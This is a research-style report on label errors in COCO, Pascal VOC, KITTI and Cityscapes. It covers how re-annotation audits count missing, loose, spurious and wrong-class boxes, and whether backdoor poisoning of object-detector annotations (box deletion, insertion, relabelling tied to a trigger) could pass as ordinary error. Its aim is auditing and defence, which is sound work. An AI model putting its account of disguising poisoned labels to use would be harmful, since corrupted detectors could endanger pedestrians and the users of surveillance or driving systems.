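# Annotation errors in COCO, Pascal VOC and driving datasets, and whether they can hide data poisoning

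## Box annotations, their errors and their poisoning

Object detection is a branch of computer vision in which a program finds the objects in an image, draws a rectangle around each one and names its class, such as car, person or bicycle. Self-driving cars use it to detect pedestrians, and surveillance systems use it to detect people and vehicles. A detector learns from photographs in which people have drawn and labelled the rectangles. Researchers use a few public collections of such photographs, including COCO, Pascal VOC, KITTI and Cityscapes, to both train and test detectors.

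Annotators who draw thousands of bounding boxes make mistakes, such as missing a distant cyclist or labeling a statue as a person. An attacker can also alter the boxes deliberately to make a detector fail in a chosen way. This is a form of data poisoning, which means corrupting training data to change what a model learns. An auditor who opens the annotation file finds wrong boxes in either case, and has to judge whether deliberate errors could be hidden among the accidental ones.

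### What a detector learns from a box

In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) write an annotation as only five numbers, a class number followed by the coordinates of the box's top-left and bottom-right corners. An image has one annotation per object, and COCO images contain about seven objects on average, as Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) note in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*.

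Training works by comparison. The detector puts forward candidate boxes, and the training program measures how well each one fits the annotated boxes. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0.

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector that attack papers and re-annotation studies still use. The detector covers the image with roughly 2,400 positions and tries nine reference boxes at each, which makes over 21,000 candidates. A candidate serves as an example of an object if its IoU with an annotated box exceeds 0.7 or if it is the best fit for an annotated box. Any other candidate serves as an example of background if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3. Training excludes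 the rest.

If a pedestrian stands apart from everyone else and her box is missing, the candidates that cover her no longer overlap any annotated box. They fall below 0.3 and become background examples, along with road, wall and sky, because the procedure has no category for unannotated objects. Newer designs have the same effect. DETR, introduced by Carion and colleagues, outputs a fixed number of predictions, pairs each annotated box with exactly one of them, and trains the rest to predict "no object". These unpaired predictions carry a tenth of the normal weight in the classification part of the training error, so the detector is still trained to miss the pedestrian, but less strongly.

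Missing boxes harm detectors less than one might expect. Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, removed 30% of the boxes of every class in Pascal VOC and trained Faster R-CNN on the rest. Its mean average precision, the standard accuracy score for detectors, fell from 81.3 to 76.8 out of 100. With half the boxes removed, it fell to 69.1. The detector still scored unlabelled objects above real background, though with less confidence, and mean average precision depends mainly on that ranking. Michielsen (2024), in *Every human makes mistakes*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft, found much the same with the newer detector YOLOv8. Removing 30% of the boxes in Pascal VOC lowered its result on a stricter version of the score from 0.541 to 0.519. Missing boxes did more harm on drone photographs full of small objects, where the score fell by about 30% with half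 the boxes removed.

So dataset makers can tolerate many missing boxes. An attacker who deletes boxes at random also achieves little, which is partly why the published attacks change only selected boxes.

### Four kinds of error in one street image

An example is a street photograph, 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high, from a dataset whose classes are car, person, bicycle and motorcycle. It shows a car at the kerb, a woman on the pavement, a bicycle against a lamp post, and a postbox, which belongs to none of the classes. A correct annotation file has three lines, one each for the car, the woman and the bicycle. A labeller can make four kinds of error. A box is missing when a visible object of a listed class has no annotation. A spurious box encloses no object of any listed class. A wrong-class box is well placed but names another class. A loose box belongs to a real object but fits it badly.

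| Error | Correct line | Line in the file | Honest cause | Poisoner's edit with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing box | person 600 250 680 490 | none | The labeller overlooks the woman | Deletion |
| Spurious box | none | person 500 300 540 400 | The labeller takes the postbox for a person | Insertion |
| Wrong class | bicycle 800 350 920 450 | motorcycle 800 350 920 450 | The labeller misreads the bicycle | Relabelling |
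| Loose box | car 100 300 400 500 | car 250 300 550 500 | The labeller drags the box 150 pixels too far | None of the three main edits |

In the loose box example, the true box and the misplaced one each cover 60,000 square pixels. They share 30,000 and together cover 90,000, so their IoU is one third. If the labeller had slipped by only 50 pixels, the IoU would be 0.71 and most people would call it a decent box. The same slip lowers IoU more on a smaller object, and for the woman, who is 80 pixels wide, the IoU would be 0.23.

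The cutoff for a badly placed box is a convention. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) re-annotates large parts of all four datasets and compares the new boxes with the published ones. An object counts as misaligned when its highest IoU with any published box is above 0.1 but at most 0.5, and as missing when that IoU is 0.1 or less. A class error requires an IoU above 0.7, so that both boxes clearly mark the same object. Under these rules, a shift of 70 pixels would make the woman count as missing instead of loosely boxed, and the published box beside her would match nothing.

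The four lines of the table don't record a motive. To imitate honest mistakes, Michielsen wrote scripts that delete boxes, add boxes with arbitrary classes, shift boxes and swap class names, and a poisoner would make the same edits. If the deletion script removed the woman's line, the file would be the same as if a poisoner had removed it. The script picks lines at random, though, while a poisoner follows a plan. Real labellers' errors fall somewhere between random and planned. A regular pattern alone doesn't prove intent, because honest labellers can make systematic errors too. Michielsen mentions that Chadwick and Newman, in earlier work on label noise, simulated people systematically swapping classes that look alike.

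### Four datasets, and the gaps their rules allow

COCO is a dataset for training models to recognise everyday objects in cluttered, natural scenes. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) report in *Microsoft COCO* that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled 2.5 million objects in 328,000 images. The 2017 detection release has about 118,000 training images, 5,000 validation images and 80 classes. Pascal VOC comes from a series of recognition benchmarks that ran from 2005 to 2012. It is much smaller, with 20 classes, about 11,000 images and 27,000 boxes, and its annotators had official written guidelines.

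The other two datasets are used for research on self-driving cars. KITTI shows mostly suburban traffic around Karlsruhe and has 7,481 images with public labels. Penquitt and colleagues found no explicit labelling policy for it and inferred one from the annotations. Cityscapes covers denser inner-city streets. For *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016), in-house annotators labelled 5,000 images in detail, spending more than an hour and a half on each, including quality control. They traced outlines, from which others later derived boxes. When two annotators independently labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels.

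Each dataset's rules let annotators leave some objects without their own boxes, so a missing box is not always an error. In a crowd region, annotators may mark a group of objects as a whole. COCO uses crowd regions for dense groups, and its makers asked each worker to mark at most ten objects of any one category per image. Cityscapes has group labels for people and for bicycles. In an ignore region, annotators don't have to mark anything. KITTI calls these regions "don't care", and Cityscapes has a "void" label for anything unclear, which training and scoring both skip. Pascal VOC instead flags individual objects as "difficult".

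Most of the missing boxes that Penquitt and colleagues found in KITTI lie inside "don't care" regions, so an auditor has to decide how to treat these regions before counting errors. If a training program discards the region annotations and keeps only the ordinary boxes, it treats every person inside those regions as background. Excluding the regions from training avoids this.

### Who can change the file, and what for

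Much of the research on poisoning object detectors concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and set off by a visible feature called the trigger. The model scores about as well as a clean one on images without the trigger, so a routine accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defences, distinguishes three outcomes of a backdoor attack: the detector misnames an object, fails to report it, or reports one that is not there.

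Each outcome has a matching edit to the annotations. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) added a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and changed the annotations. They deleted boxes to make objects vanish, inserted boxes to make phantoms appear, and changed class names, without moving the boxes, to make the detector misclassify objects. Deleting a box affects training in the same way as accidentally leaving a pedestrian unlabelled. If the box is absent whenever the trigger is present, scoring such objects as background lowers the training error, so the model learns to do it.

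Three kinds of people can make these edits. An individual labeller reaches only part of the data, and redundancy limits the effect of any one person's work. In COCO, eight workers checked each image for the categories in it, and a category counted if any of them marked it, so one worker could not remove a category at that stage by leaving it unmarked. A labelling contractor handles every annotation in the order. Zhao and colleagues study this kind of attacker, in a setting where the customer supplies the images, buys only the labels, and even audits the data when it is returned.

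Somebody who re-hosts a dataset can alter anything in it. Chan and colleagues assume an adversary who posts an altered copy online and takes no part in the training. This is in one respect the easiest case to audit, because a line-by-line comparison with the official release reveals every changed annotation. New labels from a contractor can't be checked this way because they have no original to compare against.

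Access also determines which attacks are possible. In the classic version, as *DETOUR* (2026) describes it, the attacker adds a trigger to some of the training images and changes their annotations, which leaves evidence in both the pixels and the annotation file. A label-only attack leaves the pixels untouched and relies on a trigger already present in the photographs. For example, Zhao and colleagues use the spatial relation between a person and an umbrella held overhead. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) presents an equivalent attack on image classifiers, which assign a class to a whole picture. It also describes attacks that alter the images but keep the labels correct, which an audit of annotations cannot catch. Such an audit matters most for label-only attacks, because the wrong annotations are the only evidence.

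### The cover argument

Experiments in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* show that a backdoor does not need doctored images, contrary to a common view of outsourced labelling that the paper describes. According to the same view, a few wrong labels hardly affect the final model. This suggests a worse possibility, which can be set out as an argument in four steps.

1. Detection datasets contain many annotation errors.
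2. A poisoning attack needs to change only a few annotations.
3. The changed annotations look like ordinary errors.
4. An auditor who expects ordinary errors will therefore let them pass.

There is some merit to the argument that ordinary errors in detection datasets make planted ones much harder to notice. Penquitt and colleagues found, on their most inclusive count, missing boxes equal to 8% of the published annotations in Cityscapes and 57% in KITTI, while Zhao and colleagues poisoned 1.5% of the training images in COCO.

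Those percentages are not directly comparable, though. If 100 images hold seven boxes each and an attacker deletes one box, the attack changes 1% of the images but 0.14% of the boxes. A fair comparison is between the background error rate (the share of annotations or objects affected by unintended errors before any attack) and the edited-box share (the number of annotations an attack changes divided by the total number in the training set).

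The claim that the edits look like errors may also hold for each edit alone but not for all of them together. One deleted pedestrian looks like an oversight, but a thousand deleted pedestrians who share a trait may not look like a tired labeller's mistakes. The last step also assumes that an auditor who finds an ordinary error leaves it uncorrected.

The argument therefore has to pass three tests. The first is whether the planted edits would push a dataset's error total above what an auditor already expects, given that the total is known only roughly. The second is whether the planted edits differ from honest mistakes in class, size, position or surroundings, since a backdoor works only if the wrong annotations occur together with the trigger. The third is whether a reviewer or a program, looking at one place in one image, can tell if the annotation there is right. A reviewer can restore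 the woman's box without knowing whether an annotator missed her or an attacker deleted the box.

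## How to measure the error rate of a detection dataset

To count the wrong annotations in a dataset, an auditor has to check the published labels (the original annotations) against a careful re-annotation of the same images (the validated annotations). Penquitt and colleagues made validated annotations for the 5,000 COCO validation images, the public KITTI images, and the training and validation images of Pascal VOC and Cityscapes. Several of their choices change the error rate, some severalfold, so an auditor has to know the procedure to interpret the result.

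### Annotating the images a second time

If the second group of annotators follows different labelling rules from the first, the comparison measures the change of rules as well as the mistakes. Penquitt and colleagues followed the official guidelines of Cityscapes and Pascal VOC closely, but had to infer the rules for COCO and KITTI from the existing boxes. They also asked annotators to box every visible object, even inside crowd and "don't care" regions, so their counts include boxes that the original rules did not require.

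The annotators, hired through a crowdsourcing company in India, first marked objects with points. Each looked at one image and one class at a time and put a point on anything that might belong to the class. Three people did this in turn for every image and class, each seeing the earlier points and adding any that were missing. An object with no point after the third pass was left out unless an expert noticed it later.

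Next, an annotator looked at one point at a time and drew a tight box around the object there. A second annotator checked each box and corrected it if necessary. Experts then looked through the boxes for objects that everyone had missed. For COCO, they did this class by class on a selection of the images.

At least eleven people then voted on the class of each box or answered "can't solve". The result for each box is a vote count per class, such as eight for bicycle and three for motorcycle, instead of a single class. About half of the COCO boxes received 22 votes or more because they went through further rounds.

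The voting screen showed the class of the original point first, and people tend to accept a suggestion. To measure this effect, annotators voted again on samples of 1,000 objects without a suggestion. For kitchen objects in COCO, the suggested class received 90% of the votes on average with the suggestion and 73% without it. A statistical correction removed more than half of this difference. The suggestion had no such effect in KITTI.

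Finally, experts removed duplicate boxes, which can occur when one annotator marks a vehicle as a car and another marks it as a van. The experts checked pairs of overlapping boxes, starting with the highest IoU, and stopped once duplicates became rare.

| Step | Average time in COCO |
|---|---|
| Mark points | 2.5 seconds per image, class and annotator |
| Draw or check a box | 6.9 seconds per point and annotator |
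| Vote on the class | 2.3 seconds per vote, 21 seconds for eleven votes |

The budget for all four datasets was 5,000 hours of annotation at €4.50 an hour, or €22,500. Based on the times in the table, marking points in 5,000 images, for 80 classes and in three passes, takes about 830 hours, much of it spent confirming that a class is absent. Drawing the boxes takes about 220 hours and voting about 610. At the same pace, COCO's 118,000 training images would need about 39,000 hours, and Penquitt and colleagues left them out for lack of budget. The error rate for COCO therefore comes from validation images, although a poisoner would edit training images. An auditor who applies it to the training set assumes that annotators worked equally well on both.

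For the Cityscapes training images, annotators used a method that takes less work. They saw the original boxes, accepted them as given and only added missing objects. This finds missing boxes, but it cannot show how many of the original boxes fit badly.

### Matching the original boxes to the new ones

A program then compares the two sets. It pairs validated boxes with original boxes, highest IoU first, uses each box only once and accepts no pair with an IoU below 0.5. A validated object without a partner counts as an error. The cutoffs given earlier then settle the type of error, with "misaligned" as the audit's term for a loose box:

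| Highest IoU with an original box | Both boxes name the same class | The boxes name different classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | Missing | Missing |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | No error | No error |
| Above 0.7 | No error | Wrong class |

Mildly loose boxes don't count as errors. The car in the earlier street example is 300 pixels wide, so its box could be almost 100 pixels too far to one side before the IoU fell to 0.5. A box with an IoU of 0.6 and the wrong class name also counts as correct.

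Crowded scenes cause a more serious problem for an auditor looking for deleted boxes. Suppose the woman in the street example, whose box is 80 pixels wide, has a companion of the same size, and their boxes overlap by 20 pixels. If only the companion has a box in the original file, the woman's IoU with that box is 20/140, or 0.14, so she counts as misaligned even though she has no box. This seems to be common. In the Cityscapes training images, the annotators left the original boxes alone, so the 1,130 objects that count as misaligned are probably new objects that overlap a neighbour's box. Penquitt and colleagues acknowledge that no cutoff perfectly separates missing boxes from misaligned ones, so an auditor should read the two counts together.

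Spurious boxes, such as one around a postbox, appear in none of the three counts because the comparison starts from objects in the validated set. Original boxes without a match in that set go into a separate list, which someone has to check by hand.

Two filters then decide which errors count. One sets a minimum height for the object, and the other sets a minimum share of the votes for its class. With eleven votes, 50% means at least six votes and 80% means at least nine. Together they change the number of missing boxes in COCO by a factor of six:

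| Minimum height of the object | At least 50% of the votes | At least 80% of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16,219 | 11,855 |
| 25 pixels | 7,224 | 5,949 |
| 40 pixels | 3,182 | 2,685 |

Most of the missing boxes belong to small objects, and many annotators would consider leaving those out a matter of judgement. The 2,685 in the bottom right corner are harder to excuse. Penquitt and colleagues report the two extremes as 44.1% and 7.3% of the original annotations. The 7.3% is the number of errors left after filtering out small objects, divided by all 36,781 original boxes, including those of small objects, so it is not the share of tall objects that lack a box.

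### Three missing-box rates for COCO

Even with the filters fixed, the same audit supports three very different answers to the question of how many COCO objects lack a box.

| Rate | What it counts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| 44.1% | 16,219 missing boxes | 36,781 original boxes |
| 31.5% | 16,219 missing boxes | 51,487 validated boxes |
| 13.1% | About 610 objects without an original box | 4,666 objects that experts counted in 600 images |

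The first two rates differ only in the denominator. If an image shows five people and the original file has boxes for two of them, the missing boxes amount to 150% of the original count but 60% of the visible people. Only the second figure is a false negative rate, which is the share of visible objects that have no box and are therefore wrongly treated as background in training. Errors can be compared with an attack's edited-box share only by using the first figure, because both are divided by the number of published annotations.

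A fourth figure, the 40% increase in the number of boxes, is a net change rather than an error rate, because the original boxes that the new annotators did not confirm offset some of the boxes they added.

The gap between 31.5% and 13.1% is harder to explain, because both are meant to be shares of visible objects. For the lower figure, three experts divided up 600 randomly chosen images and counted every visible object, with or without a box. They found 4,666, or 7.8 per image, while the validated annotations contain 10.3 per image across all 5,000 images. COCO is the only one of the four datasets in which the experts counted fewer objects per image than the validated set contains.

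The experts' figures imply about 6.8 objects with an original box per image, not far below the 7.4 original boxes per image in the whole set. This suggests that the experts counted differently, rather than that the 600 images were emptier than average. Perhaps they treated a shelf of books or a crowd as one object where the crowdworkers had boxed each item. Penquitt and colleagues do not explain the difference. Until someone does, 13% and 31% are both defensible false negative rates for COCO, and anyone who quotes one should say how it was measured.

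An earlier audit by the same group used another denominator. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, re-annotated the pedestrians in KITTI and compared the results with the 896 original pedestrian boxes on 1,497 images. They divided the number of missing and badly fitting boxes by the sum of these errors and the original boxes. Under strict filters, 206 errors gave a rate of 18%, and with no filters, 862 errors gave 49%. Dividing by the original boxes alone would give 23% and 96%. The 2025 audit also counted an object as missing only if its IoU with every original box was exactly zero, whereas the 2026 audit allows up to 0.1.

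### Checking the standard

The validated annotations contain errors too, and an audit should report how many. In the expert review of 600 COCO images, 6.1% of the visible objects had no validated box, less than half the rate for the original annotations.

A second check examines the original boxes that have no counterpart in the validated set, of which COCO has 3,057. Each might be spurious or might mark a real object that the new annotators missed. Reviewers checked them by hand and accepted 2,037 as real objects. After a vote on their classes, Penquitt and colleagues added 1,553 of these to the validated set, and its false negative rate fell from 6.1% to 3.6%. The reviewers rejected the other 1,020 boxes, which suggests that roughly 2.8% of the original annotations are spurious.

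In Pascal VOC, the reviewers accepted 1,021 of 1,075 unconfirmed boxes. An auditor who skipped this review and treated them all as spurious would have been wrong 95% of the time.

Class names need a separate check. An expert checked 200 randomly chosen original COCO labels and judged six to be certainly wrong, including boxes that fitted no class. This gives an estimated error rate of between 1.4% and 6.4%. The matching rule had found wrong classes in only 0.7% of the annotations, so it probably misses many. A similar check of the validated labels found about the same error rate as in the originals. That sample deliberately included many doubtful objects, so it overstates the error rate of the validated labels, but it provides no evidence that the re-annotation improved the class names.

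Extra annotators help more with naming objects than with finding them. A majority vote can settle whether a vehicle is a van or a truck only if someone has drawn a box around it. *BMD-45* (2026), which introduces a dataset of traffic-camera images, combines the work of three to nine annotators per image. With five annotators, 98.2% of the class labels already matched the final consensus, but the consensus had a false negative rate of 15.7% when compared with expert labels.

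In their audit of KITTI's pedestrian labels, Penquitt and colleagues concluded that low-quality labelling adds more errors than it removes. They tested several ways of asking annotators what a box contained. The cheapest asked only whether the object was a pedestrian and collected eleven answers per box. It introduced several hundred errors when measured against the full procedure, which collected an average of 48 answers per box. An auditor who uses such labels as the standard will count mistakes in the re-annotation as errors in the original dataset.

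### Disagreement between careful annotators

Two annotators can label the same image differently without either making a mistake. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024), in *Label Convergence*, studied this with LVIS, a dataset of about 1,200 classes that includes 5,000 images labelled twice under the same guideline. They treated one set of labels as a detector's output and scored it against the other. The annotators reached a mean average precision between 62.6 and 67.5 out of 100, and a leading detector scored 66.8.

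In most of the disagreements, one annotator had marked an object that the other had not, or the two had given it different classes. Some were differences of interpretation, as when one annotator drew separate boxes around two adjoining cupboards and the other drew one box around both. An audit that took either annotator's labels as the standard would count the other's boxes there as errors. These figures cannot be converted into an error rate for COCO, because LVIS leaves more room for disagreement than COCO's 80 classes do, and the score also penalises small differences in placement.

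Agreement drops much further when annotators follow different guidelines. Ma, Ushiku and Sagara re-annotated five classes in about 80,000 COCO images under their own rules. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst later compared the new boxes with the original ones and found an agreement score of only 28.4. They declined to treat this as a measure of annotation quality, because the two groups had followed different rules and some of the files seemed incomplete.

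Instructions can even double the number of objects that annotators mark. *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport* (Prokhorov and Kalinin, 2026) compares two sets of boxes around acne spots in the same face photographs. The first set averages 13 boxes per image, and the second, drawn by experts with instructions to mark more spots, averages 27. An auditor who took the second set as the standard would conclude that the first group had missed about half of the spots, although neither group was necessarily careless.

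Annotators also disagree about where a box should end. In *Noise-Aware Evaluation of Object Detectors*, Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung paired original COCO boxes with Ma and colleagues' corrected boxes and found an average IoU of 0.89. It was about 0.80 for boxes less than 32 pixels wide and high, and 0.97 for the largest. These figures may overstate agreement, since Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung discarded 42% of the pairs as outliers. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst also found suspiciously many identical boxes in the corrected set, which suggests that some were copies of the originals. Still, two earlier studies that compared boxes drawn by different people reported similar averages, 0.87 and 0.88.

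Careful instructions and review reduce the differences between annotators but don't remove them. For *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty in Polygon Annotation*, Zimmermann, Szeto and Ratle (2023) had several annotators trace the outlines of 24 clearly visible COCO objects. The outlines lay 0.52 pixels from the average outline before a quality review and 0.41 pixels after it. Parts with low contrast or strong curves remained uncertain.

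This disagreement is a good reason to tolerate mildly loose boxes. In *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rip currents, two experts each re-annotated 200 of the other's video frames without seeing the existing labels. Of the paired boxes, 98.3% had an IoU above 0.5, but only 67.8% had one above 0.75. An audit with a cutoff of 0.75 would have counted about a third of an expert's boxes as errors. Rip currents have blurred edges, so annotators would agree more closely on cars, but small and distant objects in street scenes have a similar problem.

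A graded measure avoids the cutoff. Prokhorov and Kalinin assign every possible pair of boxes a cost:

cost = λ × (1 − GIoU) / 2 + (1 − λ) × (1 if the classes differ, otherwise 0)

GIoU is a variant of IoU that falls below zero for boxes that are far apart, and λ sets how much placement matters compared with class. A box may also stay unpaired, for a fixed penalty. A program finds the pairing of the two sets with the lowest total penalty and reports the average. For the car in the street example, the placement part of the penalty, (1 − GIoU) / 2, is 0.14 if the box is 50 pixels off and 0.33 if it is 150 pixels off. An IoU cutoff of 0.5 would count the first as no error and the second as a full error. The method suits comparisons between two annotation files, but it measures how much they disagree, not how many annotations are wrong. An auditor who wants to compare the number of errors with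 the number of a poisoner's edits still needs that count.

### Reviewing only the suspects

An audit takes much less work if a detector picks out suspicious places and people check only those. In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on each of several datasets, including BDD100K, another driving dataset, and ran it on images outside the training set. For every candidate box they computed the loss, the measure of error used in training. A high loss means that the detector's output differs greatly from the annotations. They then reviewed the 200 candidates with the highest loss in each dataset, following that dataset's labelling rules.

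| Dataset | Errors found | Missing | Spurious | Wrong class | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 34 | 2 | 3 | 26 | 3 |
| KITTI | 96 | 0 | 75 | 4 | 17 |
| COCO | 50 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 17 |
| Pascal VOC | 23 | 0 | 13 | 10 | 0 |

The full re-annotation found that missing boxes are common, but they look rare in the table because of how the program ranks candidates. The program also scores every existing annotation, and those that the detector takes for background have such a high loss that they go to the top of the list. Schubert and colleagues had noticed while working with COCO and Pascal VOC that missing boxes were the most common error, so they repeated the review using only candidates that overlapped little or not at all with an existing box. The top 200 candidates for each dataset then included 125 missing boxes in COCO and 175 in Pascal VOC.

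These numbers show only that each dataset contains at least that many errors. The 50 errors found among 200 COCO candidates don't give an error rate of 25%, because the 200 were the most suspicious candidates, not a random sample. Dividing the 50 by all the annotations in COCO doesn't give the error rate either, because nobody reviewed the rest of the candidates. For Pascal VOC, the full list has about 265,000. The reviewers also counted every case they were unsure of as correct, which lowers the count further. In KITTI, repeated errors can raise the count. Its images come from video, so one mistake, such as a box for a car that has disappeared behind a bus, can recur in several consecutive frames and be counted each time.

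For COCO, the bound is very low. Schubert and colleagues found 125 missing boxes in the 5,000 validation images. Penquitt and colleagues later re-annotated the same images and found 16,219, or 2,685 under their strictest filters.

Reviewing more candidates would raise the number only up to a point, because reviewers can check only what the detector proposes. In the KITTI pedestrian audit, under one set of filters, the validated annotations contained 330 pedestrians whose original box was missing or badly placed. Even if reviewers checked every proposal, they would find only 260 of these with one detector and 186 with another. With looser filters, up to 66% of the errors were missing from the proposals.

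An auditor with little money who needs a rate should instead draw images at random and check everything in them, as the experts did with the 600 COCO images. If a share p of n objects lacks a box, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 13.1% of 4,666 objects, the formula gives a margin of one percentage point either way, the same margin that Penquitt and colleagues report. The formula assumes that each object is drawn independently, but missing boxes tend to cluster in crowded images, and a single bookshelf can have dozens. The real margin is therefore wider, and spreading the same number of objects over more images narrows it.

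## Error rates found in COCO and Pascal VOC

The 2026 re-annotation by Penquitt and colleagues gives the fullest count of errors in either dataset. They report an inclusive count, which covers objects of any size with at least 50% of the votes for their class, and a strict count, which covers only objects at least 40 pixels high with at least 80% of the votes.

| Error | COCO, inclusive | COCO, strict | Pascal VOC, inclusive | Pascal VOC, strict |
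|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 16,219 (44.1%) | 2,685 (7.3%) | 3,654 (11.6%) | 761 (2.4%) |
| Loose box | 7,736 (21.0%) | 3,497 (9.5%) | 2,210 (7.0%) | 1,290 (4.1%) |
| Wrong class | 254 (0.7%) | 98 (0.3%) | 52 (0.2%) | 25 (0.1%) |

Every percentage, including those in the strict columns, is a share of all original boxes, whatever their size. There are 36,781 original boxes in the COCO validation images and 31,561 in Pascal VOC.

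### Missing and loose boxes

Penquitt and colleagues call missing boxes the main source of label errors. This is clearly true in the inclusive columns, but in the strict columns, loose boxes outnumber missing ones in both datasets. Most of this change is due to object size. Excluding objects under 40 pixels high removes 80% of COCO's missing boxes but only about half of its loose ones.

Some of the boxes counted as loose are really missing, so an auditor looking for deletions needs the sum of the loose and missing counts. In the strict version, that sum is 6,182 in COCO (16.8% of the original boxes) and 2,051 in Pascal VOC (6.5%).

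With no size limit, raising the required agreement from 50% to 80% cuts the number of missing boxes by half in Pascal VOC and by about a quarter in COCO. This suggests that Pascal VOC's annotators left out many objects that are hard to identify, while the objects missing from COCO are more often small ones that most people can name.

In the experts' samples of 600 images, the false negative rate was higher in Pascal VOC (18.6%, with a margin of 1.7 points) than in COCO (13.1%). In the table, by contrast, Pascal VOC appears far more complete than COCO.

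For Pascal VOC, the experts' figure is probably more accurate. The missing boxes in the table amount to only 10.7% of the validated boxes, but the new annotators overlooked 9.3% of the visible objects, and the comparison leaves out any object that both groups missed. Adding the loose boxes, some of which hide missing ones, brings the share to 17%, close to what the experts found. The experts' count also implies 2.8 objects with an original box per image, which fits the dataset's 2.7 boxes per image. COCO's two false negative rates, 13% and 31%, don't fit together in this way, so nobody can say with confidence which dataset is more complete.

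### Wrong classes

The matching rule finds few wrong classes in either dataset. The expert checked 200 original labels from each and found six that were certainly wrong in COCO and one in Pascal VOC. The estimated error rate is 1.4% to 6.4% for COCO and 0.1% to 2.7% for Pascal VOC. These ranges overlap, so the samples don't establish that COCO's class names are worse. The expert counted only labels that were certainly wrong, so these figures exclude disputes over whether something is a cup or a bowl.

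Some objects in COCO have both a right label and a wrong one. For *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues inspected thousands of COCO's masks, the outlines that mark which pixels belong to an object. In the validation images they found 410 pairs of masks that overlapped with an IoU above 0.8. Many of these pairs label one object as two classes, such as an armchair as a chair and a couch, a calf as a cow and a sheep, or a duffel bag as a suitcase and a backpack. *ObjectLab* (Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller, 2023), a paper on finding mislabelled images automatically, shows more animals labelled as both cow and sheep.

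Singh and colleagues blame the original procedure, which had no step for removing duplicates across classes. The 2026 comparison can also miss these duplicates. If a calf has one box labelled cow and another labelled sheep, the comparison matches the validated box to whichever fits better. If that is the cow box, the comparison records no class error and leaves the sheep box unmatched.

### Spurious boxes

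The only evidence of spurious boxes comes from the leftover boxes. Reviewers rejected 1,020 of these in COCO, or 2.8% of its original boxes, and 54 in Pascal VOC, or 0.2%. Of the 54 in Pascal VOC, 23 were in the training images and 31 in the validation images.

The COCO rate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because not every rejected box encloses empty background. Some are coarse boxes around several objects, and others may be duplicates, like the calf's second box.

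It could be too low because the reviewers checked only about a third of the original boxes that had no match among the validated ones. There are more than 9,000 of these unmatched boxes, since subtracting the 16,219 missing and 7,736 loose cases from the 51,487 validated boxes leaves at most 27,532 with a match. The unmatched boxes that the reviewers didn't check presumably overlap a validated object too little to be its match, or lie on one of the roughly 4,600 new boxes for which the vote produced no usable class. Any spurious boxes among them were not counted. For COCO, an auditor can give little more precise than "a few per cent".

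Tkachenko and colleagues report that they found no images with extra boxes when they examined detection datasets, but their method, ObjectLab, makes such images hard to find. It uses a detector's predictions to rank images by how likely they are to be mislabelled, and it has no explicit penalty for an annotated box that matches no prediction. An image whose only error is an extra box, such as one around a postbox, would not rank near the top.

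### Carrots, books and crowds

An auditor can learn little about any one class from COCO's average error rate, because the re-annotation gave some classes several times as many boxes and hardly changed others.

| COCO class | Original boxes | Validated boxes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot | 371 | 2,039 | +450% |
| Apple | 239 | 1,186 | +396% |
| Book | 1,161 | 3,218 | +177% |
| Person | 11,004 | 16,667 | +51% |
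| Cat | 202 | 200 | −1% |
| Dog | 218 | 208 | −5% |

People account for 5,663 of COCO's net gain of 14,706 boxes. Five of the 80 classes (people, books, carrots, chairs and apples) make up 78% of the gain. Annotators rarely overlook a cat, which is usually large and on its own in a photograph, but they can more easily miss individual carrots in a pile.

Thirty classes shrank, including televisions, which fell from 288 to 172, and hot dogs, which fell from 127 to 54. The lost boxes weren't necessarily spurious, because an object drops out of the validated set if no class wins more than half of the votes, and moves to another class if the voters prefer that one. Penquitt and colleagues attribute the shifts in classes such as television and stop sign mainly to ambiguous objects and inconsistent criteria.

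Much of the growth comes from COCO's crowd rule, because the re-annotation boxed every member of a crowd separately. One original box around a group can therefore produce many errors, and the size of the group affects whether they count as missing or loose boxes. If the original box surrounds a shelf of 20 equally large books, each book fills about a twentieth of it and has an IoU of about 0.05, so the comparison counts 20 missing boxes. If it surrounds a bunch of four bananas, each banana has an IoU of at most about 0.25, so the comparison counts four loose boxes.

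Penquitt and colleagues attribute "a substantial proportion" of COCO's missing boxes to crowd regions but give no number. An auditor could calculate one by removing every validated object that lies inside a crowd region of its own class and counting the missing boxes again. Some would remain, because Singh and colleagues show apples and doughnuts that lack masks in images with no crowd region to account for them. They also found single masks that covered several bananas or dogs but were not marked as crowds. After making their other corrections, they re-marked the roughly 100 group masks still in the validation images as crowds.

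The classes differ much less in Pascal VOC than in COCO. The number of boats rose by 18%, dining tables by 16%, chairs by 15% and people by 13%, while cats and dogs fell by about 1%. People account for half of the net gain. The number of sheep fell by 7% in Pascal VOC but rose by 73% in COCO, perhaps because COCO has more flocks that its annotators treated as crowds.

### Pascal VOC's "difficult" flag

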